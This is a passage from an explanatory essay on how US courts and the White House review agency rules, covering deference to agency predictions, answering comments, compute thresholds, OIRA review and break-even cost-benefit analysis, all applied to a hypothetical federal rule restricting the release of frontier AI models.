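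White let NHTSA decide how far the surveys applied to other drivers. But discounting them showed only that nobody knew how much belt use would rise. NHTSA had also overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts occasionally, and automatic belts might well have protected them on their other trips.

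The opinion doesn't require an agency to wait for certainty. The available data often don't settle a question, so the agency has to use its judgment. But it cannot just announce that there is "substantial uncertainty". It has to describe the evidence it has, connect that evidence to its choice and, in general, explain why it is acting before looking for more. The same test applies to adopting and cancelling safety rules.

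For the example rule, the department could explain that a developer cannot recall published model weights, that a larger study of novices would take a year, and that several new models will come out before then. These are reasons to act now, and a commenter can dispute each of them. "The science is unsettled, so we are requiring tests" would be a poor explanation because it gives no such reason.

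Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting on the detachable belts, thought NHTSA's explanation was "by no means a model" but good enough. He considered a change of president a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing a program's costs and benefits. The majority ordered NHTSA to reconsider its decision, but not to restore the requirement. According to a Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation then adopted a new requirement, phased in over four years from September 1986.

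### Room for predictions

Earlier the same month, the Supreme Court had been much more forgiving in a case about nuclear waste, *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the environmental effects of reactor fuel for licensing decisions. Its staff believed that someone would develop a way to isolate the most dangerous waste permanently, so the commission assumed that buried waste would release nothing, which the Court called the "zero release" assumption. This was optimistic, but the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same estimate. The justices unanimously upheld the assumption and said that courts must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science within its own field.

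In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an agency with very little data. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relaxed its limits on owning several media outlets and predicted that this would have minimal effect on how many women and minorities own stations. A federal appeals court told it to find better evidence through new empirical research or in-depth theoretical analysis. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021) notes that the FCC had repeatedly asked the public for information on this and considered what little it received. Nobody had submitted evidence that the change was likely to harm minority or female ownership, and agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies, as Amy Howe, who reports on the Court, explained.

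The railroad case, *Seven County*, extended this deference to an agency's decisions about how much to study. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the Surface Transportation Board for not fully analyzing the oil drilling and refining that an 88-mile line in Utah might encourage. The Supreme Court said that agencies may draw a "manageable line" around what they examine, and that courts should accept their choices if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

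Agencies' lawyers now quote that phrase often, but *Seven County* concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to write a report and leaves them free to build the project anyway. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) concludes that the usual level of deference presumably still applies when a flawed report means the agency failed to consider all relevant factors or explain its action. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit said *Seven County* gives courts a modest role in reviewing reports under that Act. The Commerce Department could cite the case for its general remarks about scientific judgment, but the example rule, unlike a report, would directly stop companies from selling a product.

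### The unanswered comment in Ohio v. EPA

The Clean Air Act requires states to keep their pollution from harming air quality in states downwind. The EPA decided that 23 states had no adequate plan for ozone and imposed a single federal plan on all of them. It chose the pollution controls by looking for the point at which more spending in those states would improve the air downwind very little.

Commenters warned that courts might take some states out of the plan and that the EPA would then need a new assessment. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, courts had taken out 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the EPA had planned to address. The EPA's only response to the warning had been a severability clause, which kept the plan in force for whichever states remained.

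The Supreme Court found this inadequate in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), by five votes to four. The clause showed that the EPA knew about the problem, but, as Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, "awareness is not itself an explanation". The agency had not explained why the same controls would still be cost-effective with fewer states. It published an explanation in April 2024, after the justices had heard the case, but the Clean Air Act doesn't allow courts to consider reasons given that late. The decision was preliminary and suspended the plan for the challengers during their lawsuit because the Court found they were likely to win.

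Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, argued that the EPA had set its limits industry by industry from nationwide data, so the number of states did not affect them. She thought the commenters had mainly objected to the order in which the EPA acted. She was probably right on the technical point, since the EPA's late explanation also said that each plant would face the same limits however many states remained. The rule might have survived if the EPA had included that explanation from the start.

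### Which approach a court is likely to take

*Prometheus* and *Ohio* are easier to reconcile than their different results suggest. In *Prometheus*, the FCC asked for data, received little, and explained its prediction. In *Ohio*, the EPA did not answer an objection to a premise of its calculation. Judges can uphold a rule despite missing data if the agency looked for the data, but they are much less likely to uphold one that the agency has not adequately explained.

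Judges therefore tend to defer when the parties disagree about a forecast, the size of a risk or the weight of a study, especially if the agency has admitted what it doesn't know. They are more demanding when a challenger can point to a specific question the agency never answered in the record, since a judge can notice that gap without scientific training. The department could expect deference on its estimate of how much a model helps an attacker, but not on a final rule that ignored developers' questions about users switching to foreign models.

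Courts also consider how easily the agency could have obtained the evidence. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about swearing on television, Justice Antonin Scalia rejected a demand for proof that it harms children, because nobody could run a long experiment that deliberately exposed some children to it. He distinguished such proof from data an agency can readily get. Nobody can release a dangerous model to see whether terrorists succeed with it, so a court should not require that evidence. Laboratory trials with novices and harmless tasks are possible, and if the department acted without them, it would have to explain why.

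The deferential cases don't guarantee a win even for the FCC. In *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC* (2025), the media ownership case that Bolinder prefers, the Eighth Circuit also struck down as arbitrary the FCC's decision to keep a ban on owning two of a market's top four television stations. It rejected most of the broadcasters' other claims and delayed the order on that ban by 90 days.

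### How often agencies win

Miles and Sunstein's *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), the best-known count of these cases, covers published appeals court decisions from 1996 to 2006 that reviewed the EPA for arbitrariness or the National Labor Relations Board for lack of substantial evidence. The agencies won about 64% of the time. Democratic appointees upheld liberal decisions more often than conservative ones, and Republican appointees did the opposite.

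Richard Pierce's *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?* (2011) compared published studies of several review standards and found that courts upheld roughly 70% of agency actions, with little difference between the standards. The rate can be much lower for a particular administration. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, tracked challenges to the first Trump administration's regulatory actions and put its success rate at a little over one in five. The institute counted a case as a loss if the agency withdrew its action after being sued, which lowers the figure. Agencies lost many of these cases because they skipped procedures or explained their decisions poorly.

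None of these counts predicts how an AI rule would fare in court, because they cover familiar programs and because companies sue over only some decisions. The counts are also separate from the Center for Progressive Reform's 57% figure, which measured whether courts accepted an agency's reading of its statute.

### Disclosing data that is secret

*American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008) concerned an agency's duty to disclose technical studies. Amateur radio operators feared that internet service over power lines would interfere with their signals, and the FCC had published its staff's studies of the problem with parts blacked out. The D.C. Circuit ordered it to release the missing parts, reasoning that an agency cannot rely on the sections of a study it likes and hide the rest. Then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that this disclosure duty has little basis in the text of the APA.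 The Supreme Court might one day agree with him, but an agency would be unwise to count on it.

Tests of dangerous abilities raise two secrecy problems. The questions and answers may help someone build a weapon, and the results may belong to a developer. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authorization, so the Commerce Department could not simply publish a company's internal report.

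The department could still publish how testers chose the tasks, how many models they tested, how they scored the answers, how often the graders disagreed, and the results in broad categories. It could let outside experts with security clearances examine the rest and publish their conclusions, and it could offer the full material to the court under seal. These steps would not fully satisfy the disclosure duty, because a developer cannot challenge a test it has never seen. The safest course is to support the rule with public studies strong enough to justify it on their own and treat the secret results as confirmation. If the secret tests were the only evidence that models above the threshold are dangerous, the rule would be at serious risk of being struck down.

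### Comments and alternatives

An agency only has to respond to significant comments. A comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that, if true, would require a change in the rule. For example, the agency would have to respond to a comment that its cost estimate assumes no developer will publish its weights before the rule takes effect, but not to a comment that AI is overhyped.

After *Ohio*, the department's staff should list the assumptions behind their calculations and explain in the final rule what would follow if each were wrong. Suppose they justified the threshold by estimating that it covers every developer with a dangerous model, and a commenter replied that a court might exempt models with published weights. A severability clause would keep the rule in force for the remaining companies, but the department would also have to explain why restricting those companies still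 does enough good when anyone could download an exempt model.

Agencies must also consider obvious alternatives. White acknowledged that nobody can examine every conceivable option, but airbags were already one of the two ways to comply with the requirement NHTSA was cancelling. For the example rule, the obvious alternatives include access limited to vetted users, reporting without a ban, and a threshold based on what a model can do. *State Farm* is less demanding here than the asbestos case, in which the EPA had to show that no milder measure would protect people. The Commerce Department would only have to discuss these options seriously and give sensible reasons for rejecting them.

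### Changing position

For years the FCC had not punished broadcasters for a single swear word. It then changed its policy and found that Fox had broken the law by airing unscripted expletives from Cher and Nicole Richie at two awards shows. In *Fox*, the Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four. An agency has to show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It owes a fuller explanation if the change rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. (In 2012 the Court threw out the findings against the broadcasters because the FCC had not given them fair notice.)

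A 2025 case about flavored e-cigarettes, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (excerpted in Hickman and colleagues), shows how an agency can avoid this test. The Food and Drug Administration had told manufacturers that they would not necessarily need new clinical studies, then rejected applications that contained neither a randomized trial nor a long-term study of users. The companies argued that the agency had changed its rules. The Court disagreed, because the agency's guidance had always been noncommittal and had warned that weaker evidence might not be enough. This gives agencies an unfortunate incentive to keep their guidance vague. If the Commerce Department told developers exactly which tests would satisfy it, they could plan more easily, but the department would have to explain itself whenever it changed the list.

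The department could not present the example rule as a continuation of its earlier policy, because its 2024 proposal covered only reporting and the June 2026 executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The final rule should acknowledge both and identify what has changed, such as new test results. It should also account for developers who spent heavily on models before the proposal, perhaps by exempting those models or testing them first. Judges normally accept an agency's stated reasons as its real ones unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. However, a California federal court found in August 2026 that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for its speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

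### Defending the computation threshold

A model trained with slightly less computation than the threshold is no safer than one trained with slightly more. Courts accept this about numerical limits and ask only whether the agency had a good reason to set the limit near that level.

Governments have set very different thresholds for training compute. Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 operations for most models, but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25. A commenter would ask why the department picked its own figure, and citing other governments' thresholds would not be enough to explain the choice, because those thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

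*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes the case for defining frontier models by the computation used to train them. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and officials can verify it. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a threshold of 10^26 covered the next generation, whose abilities nobody had measured. This reason for choosing 10^26 no longer holds once developers have trained and tested plenty of models above that threshold.

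The rule's main weakness is that it uses computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Developers also keep learning to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, in two years. A developer could then build a model as capable as the ones that justified the rule and release it without any test.

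The California legislature tried to solve this problem in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. One version also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced that test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the bill. Capability is harder to measure than computation, and nobody can measure it before training. That timing matters less for the example rule, because it restricts release. If the department used the threshold only to decide which models to test, it could add a short capability test to identify which models need a full examination.

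The agency should compare at least two or three possible thresholds in its explanation. It could estimate how many harmless models each threshold would delay and how many dangerous ones it would miss, then explain why it prefers the balance it chose. A judge would then have little reason to overturn the choice, even if another threshold looked just as good.

### When the evidence goes out of date

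Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, show that evidence in a rulemaking record can become outdated within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If the department had proposed a rule in March on the basis that models could not do such tasks, that claim would have been false before the department could publish the final rule.

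The test doesn't involve weapons, but the department's own evaluations could become outdated just as quickly. Better models might strengthen the department's evidence of danger while undermining its threshold, its cost estimate or its reasons for rejecting an alternative. The record should also describe how testers set up each model, since differences in setup can produce gaps like the one between 100% and 70.3%. Without that description, the department and a developer could submit honest but seemingly contradictory results for the same model.

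Courts don't make agencies start again whenever something new happens. The Supreme Court observed in 1944 that if they did, agencies might never finish anything. But judges have struck down decisions based on old data when the agency had better data available. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected the EPA's 2010 approval of an ozone plan for California's San Joaquin Valley because it relied on 2004 emissions estimates and the EPA had not dealt adequately with newer ones. According to Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, the EPA argued in *Ohio* that its record had closed when courts removed states from its plan, and that it had no duty to update unless someone asked it to reconsider. That argument failed because commenters had raised the problem while the record was open.

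Updating the record can also cause delay. If new tests only confirm what the department has already published, it can usually add them without another round of public comment. If the tests are critical to the final rule, the department has to let the public comment on them. Developers may have released another generation of models by the time it has answered those comments. The department should therefore avoid relying on the scores of particular models. A finding that models trained in a certain way have gained an ability within a year of each other stays useful for longer than a table of test results from March.

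### Faster procedures and how they fail

The good cause exception applies when the usual comment procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". An agency can separately waive the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. The Commerce Department waived that wait in October 2023 for an interim rule on sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to the same Institute for Law & AI paper.

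Courts accept good cause for skipping public comment when delay would plainly lead to deaths. In 2022 the Supreme Court allowed the health-care vaccination rule to go ahead without prior comments because officials wanted it in place before winter, even though they had spent two months writing the 73-page rule. The D.C. Circuit was stricter in *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014). The FCC had skipped comments because it feared that a fund for captioned telephone calls would run out of money, but it had not shown that the fund would run out before the public could comment.

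A general fear of AI would probably fail for the same reason. The department would need evidence about a particular danger, such as a test showing that a model due for release next week gives working instructions for making a pathogen. It would also need to have acted promptly. If it had known about the danger for a year, developers would say that it created its own emergency. The exception excuses the department only from taking comments, so it would still need a statute and a reasoned explanation.

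Interim final rules, which take effect at once and invite comments afterward, are common. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal, and that they often failed to respond to the comments they later requested. An agency still needs good cause on the day it issues an interim rule, and the rule can last for years. The insurance rule that the Fifth Circuit rejected in August 2026 dated from 2021. A short-lived interim rule with a fixed expiry date would be easier to defend. Before that date, the department could collect comments and run better tests, but the restriction would lapse if it missed the deadline.

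Updating clauses are meant to avoid repeated rulemaking. The department might write a formula into the rule, so that the threshold falls automatically as training becomes more efficient. Companies could comment on the formula once, and officials would then only have to calculate each new threshold. But if the formula halved the threshold every eight months and the real pace of efficiency gains changed, the rule would become steadily worse at covering the models it was meant to cover. Letting an official set a new threshold by publishing a notice would be more flexible, but developers would argue that a notice making them newly subject to a ban is itself a rule and requires public comment. They would probably be right.

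Congress could shorten the comment period for updates, set a deadline for them or exempt them from OIRA review. It would need to word the power to update broadly, because permission to change a number doesn't necessarily include permission to measure something else. US export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they relied on theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary computers crossed it, but eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

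## Weighing costs against benefits

Even if the Commerce Department chose a sensible threshold and explained it well, opponents could object that the example rule costs more than it is worth. Whether a court would act on that objection depends on who told the department to weigh costs. Presidents order agencies to weigh them, and OIRA, a White House office, enforces those orders. Congress requires agencies to consider costs under some statutes and forbids it under others. Under the APA, an agency that ignores cost altogether may be acting unreasonably, and a judge can strike down its rule for that reason even if the statute doesn't mention cost.

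### Orders that only the White House enforces

Executive Order 12866, still the main presidential order on the subject, has required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. An agency may adopt a significant rule only after concluding that the benefits "justify" the costs. President Reagan's earlier order required the benefits to outweigh the costs, which is harder to show when some benefits have no price.

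OIRA, part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), decides which rules are significant. A rule that may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year needs a full analysis, with figures for the alternatives where that is feasible. President Biden raised this threshold to $200 million in 2023, but it has since returned to $100 million. If the example rule cost $2 billion a year, a hypothetical figure used from here on, it would need this full analysis. The department would also have to give OIRA a formal numerical analysis of uncertainty, which agencies must provide when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion.

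A rule that costs little can also be significant if it raises novel legal or policy issues. As OIRA's acting head, Clark (2025) told agencies in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* that this category includes the concerns behind the major questions doctrine. The reporting rule could therefore go to OIRA for review, even though it would probably survive a challenge under that doctrine in court.

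Each of OIRA's two reviews can last 90 days, during which other agencies and White House offices read the draft. OIRA can return a rule because the analysis is poor or because the rule conflicts with the president's priorities.

Executive Order 14192, one of two orders President Trump added in early 2025, requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to eliminate for each new one and caps the total cost of new rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* calls this order, issued on January 31, an escalation of the two-for-one requirement from his first term. The policy has continued, and the administration's 2026 regulatory plan targets 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in savings, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026).

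The ceiling applies to costs and cost savings, so an agency gets no credit for preventing a catastrophe. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* converts all amounts to 2024 equivalents at 7% a year. A $2 billion annual cost that began in 2027 would count as $1.63 billion, and the department would have to offset it with repeals. The department would certainly try to avoid this by citing EO 14192's exemption for national security functions. Order 12866 has a narrower exemption, which covers military and foreign affairs functions, and the department would have trouble showing that a rule about selling commercial software to Americans qualifies. It might therefore avoid the ten repeals but still have to give OIRA a full analysis.

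The second order, Executive Order 14215, extended OIRA review to "so-called independent agencies" (Federal Register, 2025), such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. Presidents had traditionally left these agencies out. Clark gave them until April 21, 2025 to comply fully. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its regulation of banks. Congress could once have expected AI rules to avoid OIRA review if it assigned them to an independent commission. Now it would have to write that protection into the statute, and the administration would probably call it unconstitutional.

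A developer could not sue to enforce these requirements, because Order 12866 creates no rights that a court can enforce. But the analysis goes into the administrative record, which the developer's lawyers can read. In a 2012 case about lead paint, the D.C. Circuit warned that if an agency relies on a cost-benefit analysis, a serious flaw in it can make the rule unreasonable. The department's economists would therefore have to prepare their analysis for a hostile judge as well as for OIRA.

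### Circular A-4 and the price of waiting

OMB's instructions for these analyses are in Circular A-4. Its most contested part is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. The 2003 version uses 3%, meant to reflect how people trade present for future consumption, and 7%, an estimate of the return on private investment.

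The Biden administration replaced both with a default of 2% in November 2023. Its version also recommended a global point of view when setting the scope of an analysis, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Order 14192 directed OMB to go back to the 2003 text, and OMB did so on February 12, 2025, as a chronology on the Notice & Comment blog records. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* objects that this undid evidence-based work "with a stroke of the pen" and that a statute governs how OMB writes such guidance. Agencies use the 2003 version regardless. (OMB also publishes a separate set of discount rates every year. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) makes clear that they do not apply to regulations.)

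Under the 2003 circular, agencies should also focus on effects on people in the United States and report foreign effects separately. For a rule about pandemics, that instruction can matter more than the discount rate.

### Statutes that settle the question

Congress can require or forbid an agency to weigh costs against benefits. The Clean Air Act requires air quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets them. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court read the workplace safety statute to require the strictest feasible limit on a toxic substance, which rules out a looser limit based on weighing costs against benefits. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, must find that a standard's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to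 its costs. The EPA lost the asbestos case partly because it had not compared alternatives as its statute required.

Even an agency that is barred from considering cost usually has to calculate it for OIRA. Clark defends this requirement as transparency for the public. It also gives judges a cost figure that the agency cannot legally use.

Many statutes contain only a flexible word such as "appropriate", and the leading case on those is about mercury.

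### Michigan v. EPA

The Clean Air Act told the EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. Its analysis under Order 12866 estimated that plants would pay $9.6 billion a year, and it valued the benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants, to the extent it could put a dollar value on them, at $4 million to $6 million a year. The equipment used to cut those pollutants would also remove fine particles and sulfur dioxide, which raised the estimated benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

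In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), five justices ruled against the agency because it had not considered cost when it decided to regulate. The EPA replied that it would consider cost later, when it decided how strict to be. Justice Antonin Scalia compared this to buying a Ferrari without thinking about the price because you plan to think about it when choosing the sound system. The justices could not uphold the rule based on the larger estimate of benefits because the EPA had not relied on it and, under *Chenery*, they could consider only the reasons the agency had given.

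The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back and left the EPA to decide how to account for cost, without ordering it to put a dollar value on every effect. The D.C. Circuit then left the rule in force while the EPA wrote a new finding, which it completed in 2016.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, disagreed with the majority about when the EPA had to consider cost. She agreed that a rule made with no thought for cost would be unreasonable, but she thought the agency had considered cost repeatedly at later stages. Clark cites the case for a general default rule that agencies must consider costs. Scalia, writing for the majority, was more careful and conceded that in some settings the same phrase would not include cost.

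Title I of the Defense Production Act uses almost the same words ("necessary or appropriate"), so developers would rely heavily on *Michigan* in their brief. The department should therefore say how cost affected its decision in its explanation of the rule, instead of leaving cost to an appendix. If tests for biological weapons would also catch models that help with cyberattacks, the department should claim that benefit there too.

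### Two defeats for the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a statutory duty to consider whether its rules promote efficiency, competition and capital formation. Two appeals courts have interpreted this duty as requiring serious economic analysis.

In 2010 the SEC gave some shareholders the right to put their own candidates for director in a company's official voting materials. To qualify, they had to have held at least 3% of the voting power for three years. The D.C. Circuit vacated the rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), and the SEC did not appeal. The SEC had predicted, without evidence, that boards might not spend much opposing these candidates. It had not estimated what a contest would cost, although commenters had sent in figures. It had not properly considered whether union and public pension funds would threaten to nominate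 candidates in order to win concessions. It had also been inconsistent about how often shareholders would use the rule, expecting more use when it counted benefits than when it counted costs.

The judges also faulted the SEC for relying on two studies they found unpersuasive and for discounting others. This part of the opinion is hard to reconcile with the deference to agencies' predictions in *Baltimore Gas*. The inconsistency was a better reason to reject the rule, because it takes no expertise to see that if nobody uses a right, both its costs and its benefits will be small.

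*Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023) concerned an SEC rule requiring companies that buy back their own shares to disclose daily purchases and explain their reasons. The rule was partly meant to expose executives who use buybacks to raise the share price and thereby their own pay. The SEC said it could not quantify most of the rule's economic effects, but the Fifth Circuit found that it had not addressed the data and methods the challengers suggested during the comment period. The court also found that the SEC had not shown that improperly motivated buybacks were a real problem, so the benefit of exposing them lacked support.

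The Fifth Circuit gave the SEC 30 days to fix the analysis and left the rule in force during that time. The SEC asked for an extension, but the court refused and vacated the rule in December 2023. An agency that had 30 days to estimate the value of delayed AI models would very likely fail too, unless it had started the work before anyone sued.

### When a benefit needs no price

Other judges have been much more patient. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule requiring more investment funds to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and report data. The commission could not say how much the data would help to prevent a financial crisis, and the judges answered that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". A year later the same court accepted the SEC's economic analysis of a rule on minerals from the war zone in and around the Democratic Republic of the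 Congo. Companies faced initial costs of $3 billion to $4 billion, and the SEC could not estimate how much violence the rule would prevent. (The court struck down part of the rule on free speech grounds.)

Congress had ordered the minerals rule, so the SEC did not have to prove that the rule was worthwhile. The Commerce Department has no such instruction about frontier models. But the cases suggest that to persuade judges to accept a benefit without a dollar value, an agency has to explain why no credible number exists, describe how the benefit would come about, and answer any commenter who offers a way to estimate it. Judges are less forgiving about missing cost figures, since the companies that will pay the costs can usually supply them.

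An agency can't assign an effect no value just because it is hard to measure in dollars. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit rejected fuel economy standards for light trucks because the Transportation Department had assigned no value to reducing carbon emissions. Estimates of that value varied widely, but no plausible estimate was zero. A safety group could cite this case to challenge a weak AI rule if the agency had left the risk of catastrophe out of its calculations.

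### A break-even calculation

When an agency can't estimate a rule's benefits, it can calculate how large they would have to be to cover the rule's cost. Economists call this break-even analysis, and Circular A-4 recommends it for important benefits that can't be quantified. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where the probability of an attack is also unknown.

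Here is a hypothetical calculation for the example rule. Suppose the rule costs $2 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The rule breaks even if

required cut in the yearly chance = yearly cost ÷ cost of the catastrophe = $2 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. A rule that reduced the chance of catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.6% would just pay for itself.

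This assumes the harm would come in the same year as the cost. If this year's $2 billion buys protection against a catastrophe ten years from now, the department has to discount the harm. At 3%, $500 billion in ten years is worth about $372 billion today, and the required cut rises to 0.54 points. At 7%, it is worth about $254 billion, and the required cut is 0.79 points. Under the 2% rate that OMB abandoned in 2025, the required cut would have been 0.49 points.

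The $2 billion might cover only testing and paperwork. Clark tells agencies to count opportunity costs, which here means whatever people lose while a better model's release is delayed. If each year's new models are worth $36 billion a year more to their users and makers than the models they replace, every month of delay costs $3 billion.

| Delay to new models | Total yearly cost | Required cut, harm in the same year | Harm in ten years, at 3% | Harm in ten years, at 7% |
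|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | 0.40 points | 0.54 points | 0.79 points |
| One month | $5 billion | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.97 |
| Three months | $11 billion | 2.20 | 2.96 | 4.33 |

A three-month delay matters far more than the choice between a 3% and a 7% discount rate. The department could therefore strengthen its case more by hiring enough testers to finish in two weeks than by arguing about the rate. It should also be wary of using developers' lost revenue as the cost of delay. Some customers will keep paying for the older model, and others will buy from a competitor, which then gains some of the revenue the developer loses.

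The other important input is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the figure the Transportation Department (DOT) uses for 2025. At that value, a catastrophe that killed about 35,000 people and did no other damage would cost $500 billion. At the department's 2012 figure of $9.1 million, the same deaths would cost $320 billion, and the required cut would rise from 0.4 points to 0.62.

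Agencies do change these values. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's, over the objections of the economist Kip Viscusi. It withdrew that guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A higher value doesn't always favor regulation. If delaying new models also delayed medical advances, causing 100 deaths a year, the example rule's cost would rise by $1.42 billion, and the required cut would rise from 0.4 points to 0.68 points.

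Break-even analysis shows how much a rule must reduce risk to justify its cost, but the department still needs evidence that the rule could achieve that reduction. The surveyed biosecurity experts expected virologist-level AI to add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. At $14.2 million per death, 100,000 deaths would be a loss of $1.42 trillion, so a $2 billion rule would break even if it cut that chance by 0.14 points, only about an eighth of the added risk. But if Americans made up 4% of the dead and the department counted only them, the loss would be about $57 billion. The rule would then have to cut the chance by 3.5 points, nearly three times the increase the experts expected.

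The same rule's benefits far exceed its costs when counted worldwide but fall far short when counted only domestically. The domestic figure is too low, because it leaves out the economic damage of an epidemic and assumes the smallest epidemic the survey covered. Still, the department would be unwise to publish only the worldwide figure when the circular asks for the domestic one. It could present both and explain why a disease that starts abroad is a problem for the United States.

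### Would cost-benefit analysis stop an AI rule?

People who favor AI regulation have worried that cost-benefit analysis would block it, because the costs of slower innovation are easier to see than the disasters regulation prevents. A 2024 study, based on published research and conversations with administrative lawyers, concluded that it probably would not. Most agency analyses are too incomplete to determine whether a rule should go ahead. Cecot and Hahn, whose research the study drew on, examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that agencies quantified at least some costs and some benefits for only 22% of them. Agencies withdrew about 6% of the rules they sent to OIRA, and OIRA formally returned fewer than 1%. When a president badly wanted a rule, politics usually outweighed the analysis. When courts struck rules down, the economic analysis was seldom the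 reason.

The low return rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agency that expects OIRA to object can soften or drop a rule before submitting it, and the count includes neither decision. The study acknowledged this problem and warned that a second Trump administration might bring back cost caps.

The change of administration affected almost everything the study relied on. The threshold for a full analysis is half what it was, the discount rates are higher, and independent agencies are now subject to OIRA review. The study was finished just before *Loper Bright* and *Ohio v. EPA*, and it did not examine the Fifth Circuit's buyback decision, which shows that a court will sometimes reject a rule because of its economic analysis.

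The cost caps may matter less than they appear to. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that eight of the nine deregulatory actions it examined from Trump's first term would probably have happened without the two-for-one order. Three of the five agencies it studied had not postponed any rules to comply. Ten repeals are harder to find than two, but an agency with hundreds of rules already marked for elimination may easily have enough.

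The study's main point, that political will matters more than cost-benefit arithmetic, has held up. An administration that wanted the example rule could exempt it from the caps and speed up the review, or avoid OIRA by sending an order to a single company instead of writing a general rule. An administration that opposed the rule would stop it before OIRA reviewed its analysis, and the June 2026 disclaimer of mandatory licensing suggests that the current administration would do so. Cost-benefit analysis most threatens a rule that the White House has no strong feelings about, because OIRA then has the time and freedom to take the analysis seriously. After OIRA's review, the remaining risk is in court, and it is higher than it was in 2024.

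### The argument over rare catastrophes

Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, is the best-known defender of using cost-benefit analysis even here. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he attacked strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. He argued that there are risks on every side. Releasing an AI model might help a terrorist, and holding it back might delay a vaccine, so a principle that forbids any risk would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

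But Sunstein argued in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) that when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, it can be rational to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, provided this does not cost too much. He also thinks courts should not demand too much of agencies. In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018), he imagined a $600 million rule that reduces the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount. He wrote that the agency should ideally include a break-even analysis, but that a court should not insist on one because a financial crisis is so obviously expensive.

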